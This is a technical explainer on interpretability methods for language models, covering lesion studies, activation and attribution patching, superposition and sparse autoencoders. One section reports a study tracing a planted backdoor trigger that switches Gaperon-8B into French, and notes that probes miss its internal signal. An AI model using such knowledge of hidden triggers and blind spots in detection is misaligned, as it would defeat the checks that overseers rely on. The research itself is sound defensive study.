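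The localiser shows only which units are more active. To find out what they do, the experimenter lesions them and tests the model on two tasks. If performance drops on task 1 but not on task 2, the result is a single dissociation. This is weak evidence that the tasks use different parts of the model, because task 1 may just be harder. Suppose both tasks draw on the same resource, and task 1 needs 80% of it while task 2 needs 40%. Damage that leaves 50% will ruin task 1 and spare task 2. A double dissociation also requires a second lesion that ruins task 2 and spares task 1, which no amount of damage to the shared resource could do.

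Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that each task has its own module. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that Plaut trained in 1995 to map the spellings of words to their meanings. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they benefited more from the network's recurrent (looping) connections and depended less on its feed-forward ones. Lesions to the feed-forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, and lesions to the recurrent ones mainly impaired concrete words, though neither set of connections was a module for one kind of word.

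Apparent double dissociations can also arise by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single mechanism whose apparent double dissociations come from the two tails of a bell curve. Anyone who tries hundreds of lesions and reports the two most lopsided results will probably have one in each direction. This matters more for language models than for patients, because an experimenter can lesion a model thousands of times.

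### A language network

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran the neuroscientists' localisers on 18 open models. For language, each model read 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. A unit here is one number in the residual stream after one layer, so a Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 of them. The researchers scored every unit with Welch's *t*:

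$$t = \frac{\bar a_{S}-\bar a_{N}}{\sqrt{s_{S}^{2}/240+s_{N}^{2}/240}}$$

Here *ā* is the average size of the unit's activation on sentences (*S*) or non-words (*N*), and *s* is its standard deviation. The 1% of units with the highest *t*, about 1,300 in the Llama model, are the model's "language network".

The researchers lesioned the language units in ten of the models. Given the words "The quick brown fox", the intact models continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units, Mistral-7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" and a Llama model produced "of An O of An O of". When the researchers instead lesioned the same number of random units, four of the five models whose output they print still finished the sentence correctly, and the fifth produced text about a lazy lamb.

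Removing only the top 0.125% of language units also lowered scores on three benchmarks of grammar and language understanding by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. The language units behaved somewhat like the brain's language areas. They responded most to real sentences, less to scrambled words or to nonsense with correct grammar, and least to scrambled nonsense. Small sets of them predicted people's brain activity better than random sets did, but the advantage was no longer significant with the full 1%.

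The random lesions show that the selected units matter more than most, but not that they matter for language in particular. In people, damage confined to the language areas leaves arithmetic and reasoning largely intact. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their models show nothing similar, because a model that can't understand its input fails at every task posed in words. The experiment therefore shows no single or double dissociation between language and other abilities.

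### Outliers and overlapping circuits

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) suspect that the damage has little to do with language. Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and storing those values less precisely can severely impair a model. If the localiser selects these units, zeroing them would also do severe damage, whatever their role.

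They think the localiser favours outliers because of their size, which is doubtful. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of *t* by 20, so size alone doesn't raise a unit's rank. To rank highly, an outlier would have to respond reliably more to sentences. Still, the garbled output fits their suspicion. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) cites recent work in which removing a few critical neurons made models produce repetitive noise, and "foolfoolfoolfool" looks much the same. Comparing the language units with other units of similar size would be a fairer test than comparing them with random ones.

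Hanna and colleagues studied the same question with five formal tasks, which involve getting the form of language right (making a verb agree with its subject, for example), and five functional ones, which use language to do something else, such as recalling a capital city. For each task in each of five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they looked for a small circuit that kept at least 85% of the model's performance. They replaced the activations outside the circuit with activations from an altered prompt instead of zeros.

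The circuits for formal tasks shared few connections, though they should share many if models had a single language network. The median overlap, measured as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either, was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, barely above the 0.11 for a formal task paired with a functional one. Most of what all the circuits had in common was a chain of MLP layers running through the whole model.

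Running one task's circuit on another task showed more separation. On a scale from 0 (the altered prompt) to 1 (the full model), the median score was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between formal and functional tasks. Grouping the tasks by these scores put all the formal ones together, and the grouping was clearer when the circuits consisted of whole components or single neurons. These results show partial separation, but circuits that recover about a tenth of each other's performance hardly amount to a shared network.

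Particular grammatical skills may still share units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that several kinds of agreement do, based on applying the localiser to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Researchers also disagree about the human language network. Hanna and colleagues cite critics who think the case for it relies too heavily on brain scans, and others who question the division between formal and functional language.

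### Reasoning and social understanding

AlKhamissi and colleagues tried two further localisers. Neuroscientists use the first, which compares hard sums with easy ones, to find brain areas that respond to many kinds of demanding task. They use the second, which compares stories about people who hold false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, to find areas involved in thinking about other minds. Lesions based on the first localiser had the expected effect on reasoning in only three of ten models, and lesions based on the second had the expected effect on social understanding in only four.

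A larger study involving two of the same researchers had less favourable results. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images, with up to 90 billion parameters. They zeroed the top 1% of units from each localiser and compared the effect with zeroing random units or the least active ones. Zeroing the top units did not do significantly more harm than both alternatives on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, zeroing the least active units did the most harm.

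The localisers also failed to separate the two abilities. On all three social benchmarks, lesioning units picked by the arithmetic localiser lowered scores more than lesioning units picked by the social localiser. Jamaa and colleagues suggest using more varied stimuli, since the social localiser has only ten stories of each kind. That may help, but a unit that is essential to a task can be equally active in both conditions, and a contrast between them would miss it.

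### English and Chinese

Two languages are a better pair for testing for a double dissociation than language and arithmetic, because a model that has lost one language might still understand questions in the other. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for a double dissociation between English and Chinese in 17 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters.

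They ranked MLP neurons by multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's loss (its prediction error) changes with that activation. The product is a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the activation were zero. They then zeroed the top neurons for one language and measured the increase in loss, Δ*L*, on 44 new sentences in each. Each lesion gets a selectivity score:

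$$S_{\text{zh}} = \Delta L_{\text{Chinese}}-\Delta L_{\text{English}}\quad\text{(Chinese neurons zeroed)}$$

$$S_{\text{en}} = \Delta L_{\text{English}}-\Delta L_{\text{Chinese}}\quad\text{(English neurons zeroed)}$$

A double dissociation requires both scores to be reliably positive. The Chinese score was positive in all 17 models, but the English score was reliably positive in only 5, so only those 5 showed a double dissociation. They ranged from the smallest model to the largest, with no clear trend.

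Wu and colleagues also added the two selectivity scores. The sum was reliably positive in every model, which they interpret as each lesion hurting its own language more. But the sum can be positive even if the lesions don't separate the languages. Suppose every lesion raises the loss twice as much for Chinese as for English, and the Chinese lesion is ten times as severe as the English one. The Chinese lesion might then raise the loss by 20 for Chinese and 10 for English, and the English lesion by 2 and 1. The selectivity scores would be 10 and −1, and their sum would be 9. Several of the models have this pattern. In Llama-3.1-70B, the scores were 8.8 and −4.2, although the second was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

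The result also depended on how they ranked the neurons. In nine models, they also ranked neurons by how much more strongly they fire for one language than for the other. With this ranking, Chinese and English selectivity were each significant in seven of the nine models. Wu and colleagues say that the asymmetry flips, though on these counts it disappears. The two rankings select different neurons because a neuron can be very active in a language without the model's predictions depending on it much.

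Their audit covered three other supposed parallels with brains, and two of these also depended on the method. Steering, which means adding a direction for a concept such as Paris to the residual stream, appeared to work better in larger models, but only with a particular combination of strength, layer and scoring method. Correcting any one of these removed the trend. Neurons tuned to numbers seemed only to increase or decrease their response steadily as numbers grew, because the researchers had ranked neurons by linear correlation. A ranking that allowed other shapes also found neurons that responded most strongly to a particular number.

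The fourth result, that a probe could recover a city's latitude and longitude from the activations, held in all 17 models. It was the only result obtained without selecting neurons or intervening on the models, so it doesn't show that the models use this geographic information.

### Separate functions in shared neurons

Single neurons may also be the wrong parts to lesion. Suppose one function depends on the sum of two neurons' activations and another on their difference. Zeroing either neuron damages both functions, but removing only the sum leaves the difference intact.

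Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, lesioned small recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. In one type of network, lesioning individual neurons gave a double dissociation score of 0.00 for these two tasks. Lesioning groups of directions instead raised the score to 0.37 when the directions were at right angles to each other, and to 0.47 without that restriction.

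They report a similar separation between grammar and meaning in language models. The evidence there is weaker, because they tested which sentences were close together in each group of directions rather than what the model could do after a lesion.

### Artificial aphasia

Neurologists also learn from the kinds of errors patients make. Aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, comes in several types. People with Broca's aphasia speak in halting fragments, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) argues that lesions can reproduce such types in language models.

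*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) found much less resemblance to human aphasia. The study lesioned five models of about 1 billion parameters and scored over 112,000 outputs on a checklist of symptoms. Some lesions produced symptoms closer to those of one patient group than another. But the frequency and mix of symptoms mostly differed from the human pattern, and a label such as "Broca's" hides this difference.

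*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes a search for lesions that produce a chosen type of aphasia. A classifier trained on patients' speech scored each lesioned model's retelling of Cinderella or instructions for making a sandwich, and the search added attention heads to the lesion until the classifier identified the text as the target type. The search succeeded in 38 of 42 settings, and experts agreed with 90% of the classifier's labels. The classifier also had a category for machine noise, which, according to the paper, earlier methods often produced instead of aphasia. The search chose heads for the symptoms they caused, so its success is weak evidence that those heads specialise in anything. The lesions for different types of aphasia also overlapped a good deal.

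### Predicting brain scans with a lesioned model

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used lesions to study why language models predict brain activity. In the scanner, 112 people listened to *The Little Prince* for about 100 minutes in their native English, Chinese or French. For each small region of each brain, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts its activity from a model's final-layer activations on the same text. They measured the correlation between predicted and real activity on parts of the recording they hadn't used for fitting.

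In six models, Cui and colleagues zeroed the 1% of weights that mattered most across all three languages. The correlation with brain activity fell by about 60%, but the lesion also destroyed the models' ability to predict text. In one model, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, whereas giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score only about 150,000. A model in that state could hardly be expected to predict brain activity well. Cui and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but note that the drop in correlation was concentrated in the brain's language areas and that they also compared the lesion with random ones.

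Their lesions to weights important for a single language are more informative, because the models still worked afterwards. Each lesion mainly weakened predictions for native speakers of the matching language. Lesioning English or French also weakened predictions for speakers of the other more than for Chinese speakers. Cui and colleagues conclude that the brain, too, combines a shared system with smaller specialisations, but the lesions alone don't show this. A model that has become worse at French will probably represent a French story less well, so its predictions for French listeners would get worse even if the brain handled every language in the same way.

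### Controls for a lesion study

Cui and colleagues propose separating specific damage from general collapse by varying the size of the lesion and comparing lesions that harm overall language modelling equally. Roll and colleagues took a similar approach, zeroing 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in one matrix at a time and comparing attention damage with MLP damage only within the same model, layer and severity. The two kinds of damage still caused different mixtures of symptoms when matched for the total number of symptoms. The difference also held with another random seed and another program for scoring the outputs, and replacing weights with their mean instead of zero gave similar results.

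Experimenters should choose units as carefully as they choose the dose, selecting them on one set of prompts and testing the lesion on another. When Wu and colleagues used separate prompts in this way for neurons that seemed to respond to a single concept, a measure of selectivity fell from about 6 to about 2, and some neurons scored lower than neurons selected for made-up concepts. Random lesions should match the real one in number of units, layer and typical activation size, so that outliers can't explain a difference in their effects. Repeating the experiment with a second method of ranking units shows whether the result depends on the first.

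Each lesion then needs testing on both tasks, with a confidence interval for each half of the dissociation. The intact model should do about equally well on both tasks, or a difference in difficulty could look like specialisation. Wu and colleagues applied many of these controls, but they used zero ablation, and they say that mean ablation and more test sentences would strengthen the result.

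## Activation patching: copying internal states between runs

An ablation deletes everything a component carries about the prompt, so it doesn't reveal which piece of information mattered. If zeroing an MLP layer stops a model from completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the layer may have held the landmark's identity, the fact that the text is in English, or the fact that a place name comes next. Activation patching narrows this down by using a second prompt that differs from the first in a chosen respect. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts and copies an activation from one run into the same place in the other.

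### The procedure and the score

In an invented example, an experimenter uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" to find where the model handles the identity of the landmark. The experimenter measures the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose both landmark names have the same number of tokens, so every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other.

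1. In the clean run, the model reads the Eiffel Tower prompt and the program saves its activations. The logit difference is 4.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt. The logit difference is −3.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the program overwrites one activation with its saved value from the clean run. This might be the output of the sixth MLP layer at the last token of the landmark's name. All later components respond to the new value, and the logit difference is 2.6.

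The recovery score is the share of the gap between the first two runs that the patch closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2.6-(-3)}{4-(-3)} = \frac{5.6}{7} = 0.8$$

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean logit difference. Scores below 0 or above 1 are possible. The experimenter repeats the third step for every component of interest and gets a map of scores. These scores needn't add up to 1. If the landmark's identity passes through one layer and then another, restoring either layer could give a score of 0.8.

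The choice of prompts determines which components activation patching can locate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) pairs a prompt about the Colosseum with several others. Pairing it with an Italian translation would locate where the model represents the language of the text. Pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" would locate the components that determine which fact the model recalls. Patching can't detect a component that behaves the same on both prompts, so patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" misses any component that only signals that the answer is a country.

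The two prompts can also differ by an instruction. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with and without an instruction not to use the obvious answer. Rana then patched activations from the run without the instruction into layers 20–27 of the run with it. This raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 if the model had obeyed the instruction, but lowered it by up to 0.15 if the model had disobeyed. Patches to early layers had no effect.

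### Two lines of origin

Vig and colleagues were already patching activations in 2020 to measure the natural indirect effect. They ran the model on "The nurse said that" but gave one component the value it had on "The man said that". They patched attention heads and also what they called neurons, the individual numbers in the vector at the profession word after each layer. In GPT-2 small, patching 4% of these numbers had as much effect on the pronoun as patching all of them. More than half of that 4% came from the word embeddings and the first layer.

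The influential heads were in the middle layers instead. But Vig and colleagues tested heads on a different task, in which the model continues "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" with "was caring" or "was screaming". They also patched each head's attention weights rather than its output to the residual stream. Because both the task and the patched quantity differed, the two maps are not conflicting evidence about where a single mechanism is.

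Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the same operation, which they called interchange intervention, to test whether a network works like a particular program. Suppose the program adds three numbers by first computing the sum of the first two, and the hypothesis is that a certain activation in the network stores this intermediate sum. The experimenter runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, and copies the activation from the first run into the second. If the hypothesis is right, the network should answer 3 + 6 = 9.

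Neither original run gives 9, so this test is more demanding than moving the output from one known answer towards another. Researchers score it by how often the patched network gives the answer the program predicts. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) uses interchange interventions because replacing activations with zeros or means may take a model too far from activations that could really occur.

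### Restoring a state and corrupting it

The landmark example copies a clean state into a corrupted run. Researchers call this denoising, and it tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour in that setting. Noising copies a corrupted state into a clean run to test whether the behaviour needs the clean state. The two methods can give opposite results for the same component.

Suppose components A and B both feed component C, which produces the behaviour. Each has the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The experimenter patches only A:

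| How C combines its inputs | Clean A in the corrupted run | Corrupted A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C stays at 0 | C falls from 1 to 0 |
| C = A OR B | C rises from 0 to 1 | C stays at 1 |

With AND, restoring A has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A breaks the behaviour. With OR, restoring A is enough, but corrupting A has no effect because B is still clean. An experimenter who only restores states will therefore miss both inputs to an AND, and one who only corrupts them will miss both inputs to an OR. Backup heads act like an imperfect OR, since they usually make up for only part of the loss.

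Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up circuit to show how a successful restoration can be misread. In this circuit, which completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron brings back the whole behaviour, but only because its saved value comes from a run in which the head and both words were intact. The experiment shows that this value is enough to produce "Prize", but not that the neuron could compute it without the head.

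*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes searching for circuits in both directions and combining the results. This finds both inputs to a simple AND or OR, but it misses some structures. Suppose the behaviour occurs if A and B are both clean or if D and E are both clean. Corrupting A in the clean run doesn't stop the behaviour, since D and E suffice. Restoring A in the corrupted run doesn't bring it back, since B is still corrupted. The same is true of B, D and E, so all four would look irrelevant when patched one at a time in either direction. The experimenter would have to patch them in pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components.

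### Swapped words and random noise

Researchers can corrupt a prompt by swapping one name for another or by adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, as in causal tracing, a method for locating stored facts. Noise is convenient because it doesn't require a matching second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two methods in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, using 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. They restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject's name. Recovery peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with swapped names. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped names.

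Zhang and Nanda looked for the reason in GPT-2 small, on the task where the prompt names Mary twice and the right answer is "John". Three attention heads known as name movers find the right name and copy it to the output. On normal prompts, they give that name 58% of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "Mary" to "John", the heads worked as before but copied the other name. When they added noise to the second "Mary" instead, the heads gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other.

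This matters for patching because the noise did damage that a patch couldn't repair. Another group of heads normally steers the name movers away from the repeated name. Restoring that group's clean values brought back the full logit difference after a swap (a recovery of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise also made one early head look harmful, although other evidence shows that the head helps with the task. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever a suitable word exists, though they call their evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism tentative.

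The choice of swap also affects the results. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the repeated name, they found only one of the three name movers. When they replaced the first "Mary" and "John" with other names, they found all three with almost every version of the method. The first change mostly tests how the model determines which name to give, and the second tests where it processes the names themselves.

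### What the metric hides

Zhang and Nanda also found that the choice of metric can hide a component. GPT-2 small has two heads that reduce the score of the right name, so restoring one of them should make the model do worse. But after a swap, the right name has a probability of only 0.03, so no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a drop of about 0.027. One of the two heads lowered the probability by 0.022, so they missed it. The logit difference has no such floor, and they found both heads when they used it.

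Probabilities also exaggerate some effects. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is even cruder, because it attributes the whole effect to whichever component moves the right answer into first place.

Vig and colleagues found that the effects of patching each "neuron" in GPT-2 small alone added up to 4.0, while patching all of them together had an effect of 112. They concluded that neurons amplify one another, but much of this apparent amplification could come from their metric. They measured effects on the ratio of two probabilities, which grows exponentially with the logit difference. Suppose ten neurons each add 0.47 to the logit difference, whatever the others do. Each one alone multiplies the ratio by 1.6, an effect of 0.6, so the separate effects add up to 6. Together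 they multiply the ratio by 1.6^10, or about 110, an effect of about 109.

The logit difference can also mislead. In the landmark example, it is −3 in the corrupted run because the model strongly favours Rome. If a patch damages the model so badly that it favours neither city, the logit difference rises to 0 and the recovery score is 3/7, or 0.43, although the patch has restored no information about Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust this metric most, but they advise looking at each answer separately to see whether the model favours the right one more or only favours the wrong one less.

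### Attribution patching: an estimate from the gradient

Each patch requires its own run of the model, which makes a full map of a large network impractical. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates the effects of all those patches at once.

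The estimate treats the network as if it were linear near the clean run. Let *s* be the chosen metric and *z* an activation. The estimated effect of inserting the corrupted value is the change in the activation multiplied by the gradient ∂*s*/∂*z*:

$$\widehat{\Delta s} = \big(z_{\text{corrupted}}-z_{\text{clean}}\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial z}\bigg|_{z=z_{\text{clean}}}$$

If a neuron has the value 2 in the clean run and 5 in the corrupted run, and the gradient is −0.5, the patch should lower the metric by 1.5. Scoring every component on the pair of prompts takes one run on each prompt to get the activations and one backward pass to get the gradients. Wu and colleagues' ranking of neurons for English and Chinese uses the same kind of estimate, with zero as the replacement value.

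Researchers can then actually patch the components with the highest estimates. This exposes false positives with little compute, but a component whose estimate is mistakenly low may never be tested. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of these false negatives.

The first is attention close to its maximum. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions and gives one of them 99.75%. A small change in the underlying score hardly affects this share, so the gradient is almost zero. If the patch lowers the score by 8, the estimated fall in the share is 2 percentage points. The share actually falls to 12%, because the change goes well beyond the flat part of the curve. To correct this, Kramár and colleagues recalculate the attention exactly and use the linear estimate only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all heads together takes less compute than two extra runs.

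The estimate can also miss a component when its direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, the true total is 0.5, and an 11% error in the indirect effect can reduce the estimate to zero. Self-repair creates this kind of opposition, so components that later layers compensate for may be especially easy to miss. To detect such components, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer responsible for the cancellation gives an estimate that is no longer close to zero, which raises the average.

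In Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than every alternative the researchers tried, and the two corrections improved it further. They also suggest patching random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on how large an effect the search has missed. The method is less suitable for whole layers, because replacing a layer's entire output is a bigger change, which is likely to make the linear estimate worse. However, a model usually has few enough layers that an experimenter can patch each one.

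### A trigger that switches a model to French

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used patching to trace a planted behaviour in Gaperon-8B, an open model with 32 layers. Its developers had trained it to switch from English to French after a sequence of three Latin words. The trigger works 98.9% of the time. It works at least 96% of the time in four of the five other word orders, but usually fails if the words' nine tokens are shuffled.

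The clean run included the trigger. For the corrupted run, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the vectors of the trigger's tokens with noise. The metric was the average logit of a set of typically French tokens minus the average for English ones. The trigger came at the end of the prompt, so the model predicted the next word from the position of the trigger's last token.

They restored the residual stream at that position, one layer at a time. Recovery was about 1% at layer 3, rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5, and was high from layer 7 on. They concluded that attention heads in layers 3–7 gather the trigger's parts into the last position. No single head in those layers recovered more than about 3%, and the best ten together recovered 20–25%. Restoring the last layer's MLP recovered 62%, far more than any other component, so that MLP seems to turn the signal into French words.

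Kulumba and colleagues then patched in the other direction, putting the corrupted state of the last position into the clean run. This eliminated the switch to French at every layer. They conclude that the whole circuit runs through this one position. The test is most informative in the middle layers, where the signal could have stayed partly at earlier positions. In the last layers, the model computes its prediction from the last position alone, so replacing its state has to remove the effect. In the first layers, that position holds little more than the trigger's last token, so replacing its state leaves the trigger incomplete.

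Probes trained to distinguish French from English text classified the state at the last position as English through much of the middle of the network, even though the switch to French depended on that state. The probes missed information the model was using, which is the opposite of detecting information it never uses. A defence that looked for signs of French inside the model would miss the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the model's normal direction for French. They acknowledge that their evidence for this is weak, because they couldn't find a stable direction for French in those layers.

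They also repeated the main measurements by replacing the trigger's tokens with common English words such as "the" and "of" instead of adding noise. They did this because the noise had made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments or other garbled text in 6 of 10 test cases. Recovery changed by no more than about 3 percentage points at layers 7, 15 and 31, but rose from 1% to 47% at layer 3.

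Their explanation is that noise disrupts the neighbouring positions so much that later heads can't finish assembling the trigger, while ordinary words leave those heads working. They say the structure of the circuit doesn't depend on the type of corruption. That is convincing for the last layer's role but less so for how early the trigger comes together, since nearly half the effect was recoverable at layer 3 and the repeat covered only five layers and 30 prompts.

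### States that no prompt produces

A patch can also shift the output as expected without restoring the model's normal way of reaching an answer. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) studied models that take speech as input and often ignore tone of voice. They replaced the internal state at the answer position with the state from a matching recording in a different tone. The answers shifted as predicted, but the patch mostly biased the model towards one answer and didn't make it better at telling the tones apart.

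A possible problem with patching, as with ablation, is that it puts the network in a state that no input would produce. Patching avoids the arbitrary values of zero ablation because every value it inserts comes from a real run, but the combination of inserted and existing values may still be new. In the landmark example, one layer's output concerns the Eiffel Tower while the neighbouring layers' outputs concern the Colosseum.

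Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that patching only some of the numbers in a vector almost unavoidably produces states outside the natural set. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, and the natural states for one class of input fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. With enough patches, some states will always end up outside the natural set unless it fills a box with sides parallel to the axes, where every value of one number can occur with every value of the other.

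They also measured how far altered states were from natural ones for three common interventions, including ones that change a state along a chosen direction. All three produced states that differed measurably from natural ones, even when the model behaved as intended.

This is harmless if the next weight matrix maps the unnatural part of the change to zero, because the rest of the network never receives it. But Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which it is harmful. The network assigns inputs to class A or class B, and the experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to a B state. The output changes to A, as intended. For one kind of B input, however, the change comes entirely from a hidden unit that is inactive on every natural input from either class. The experimenter would conclude that the patch had revealed how the network recognises A, when it had activated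 a mechanism that the network never uses on natural inputs.

A patch like this can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same hidden unit adds to the evidence for a third class, C. The patched network still answers A in most contexts, but it now answers C in some where the evidence for C would normally be too weak. No experimenter can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend trying several and reporting how far the patched states are from natural ones. Another check is to move the patched state back among the natural states for class A. In their example, this removes the hidden unit's activity, and the output no longer changes to A.

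Their main remedy, for methods that learn which part of a state to exchange, is to add a training penalty that grows with the distance between the patched state and the average of natural states with the intended properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In small artificial networks, it also made the learned intervention work better on classes it hadn't been trained on.

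The penalty requires someone to know in advance which natural states have the intended properties. It also can't help with a plain copy from one run to another, which involves no training. Grant and colleagues don't have a general way to tell harmful deviations from harmless ones, because whether a deviation is harmful depends on the claim being made. A deviation that doesn't affect the output may be irrelevant to a claim about which information the network uses, but it can still invalidate a claim about how the intermediate layers process that information.

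## Neurons, directions and features as units of intervention

Before patching or ablating part of a network, an experimenter has to decide what counts as a part. This choice limits the result, because the experimenter can assign functions only to the parts they manipulate. For example, when Saha and colleagues lesioned single neurons in their recurrent networks, two tasks seemed inseparable, but lesioning directions in activation space partly separated the tasks.

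Directions are harder to work with than neurons. Each MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so a researcher can test every one, but the same layer has infinitely many directions. The researcher has to either choose which directions to test or train a program to search for them, and the search can return directions that do nothing when the model runs normally.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

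A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

An invented example fits three features, A, B and C, into two neurons:

$$A=(1,\,0),\qquad B=\left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right),\qquad C=\left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

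A later component reads a feature by taking the dot product of the state with that feature's direction and treating a negative result as zero. If only A is present, the component reads 1 for A and 0 for B and C, and the same holds for B or C alone. If A and B occur together, it reads only ½ for each. The scheme therefore works well if the features rarely occur together, which is plausible for text because any one passage is about very few of the things a model has learned about.

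Ablating neurons in such a network gives confusing results. Zeroing the second neuron leaves A intact but puts B and C in the same state, (−½, 0), so the later component can no longer distinguish them. An experimenter who had tested only prompts containing B would conclude that this was the neuron for B.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that researchers train to recover feature directions from recorded activations. For an activation vector *z*, it computes a strength *f* for each feature in a long list, usually much longer than the vector itself, and tries to rebuild *z* from the features' directions *d*:

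$$\hat z = b+\sum_j f_j(z)\,d_j$$

$$\text{training loss} = \lVert z-\hat z\rVert^{2}+\lambda\sum_j f_j(z)$$

Here *b* is a constant vector that the autoencoder also learns. The first part of the loss penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises large strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most and try to name it. To intervene, they change one strength and add the difference to the original activation:

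$$z' = z+\big(f_j^{\text{new}}-f_j(z)\big)\,d_j$$

This can be more precise than deleting a direction. In the three-feature example, deleting A's direction also weakens B by a quarter, because the two directions overlap. A well-trained autoencoder would detect no A on a prompt that contains only B, so the experimenter would subtract nothing. Unlike activation patching, this method also doesn't need a matched second prompt.

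The drawback is that the units now come from a second model, the autoencoder. Its designers choose the number of features and the value of λ, and depending on these choices it might learn one feature for cars or a dozen for different kinds of car. Its reconstruction is also imperfect, and whatever it misses stays in *z′* after the edit. If ablating a feature has no effect, the language model may not use it, or the autoencoder may have captured only part of it.

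Researchers still rely on these features, for instance in attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a given prompt. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool and introduced a new variant.

### A patch through a silent pathway

Instead of learning a whole dictionary, a researcher can look for a single direction that carries one property. To patch along a direction *v* of length 1, the experimenter changes how far the state extends along *v* and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. If *h* is the state in the run being patched and *h′* the state in the other run, then:

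$$h_{\text{patched}} = h+\big(v\cdot h'-v\cdot h\big)\,v$$

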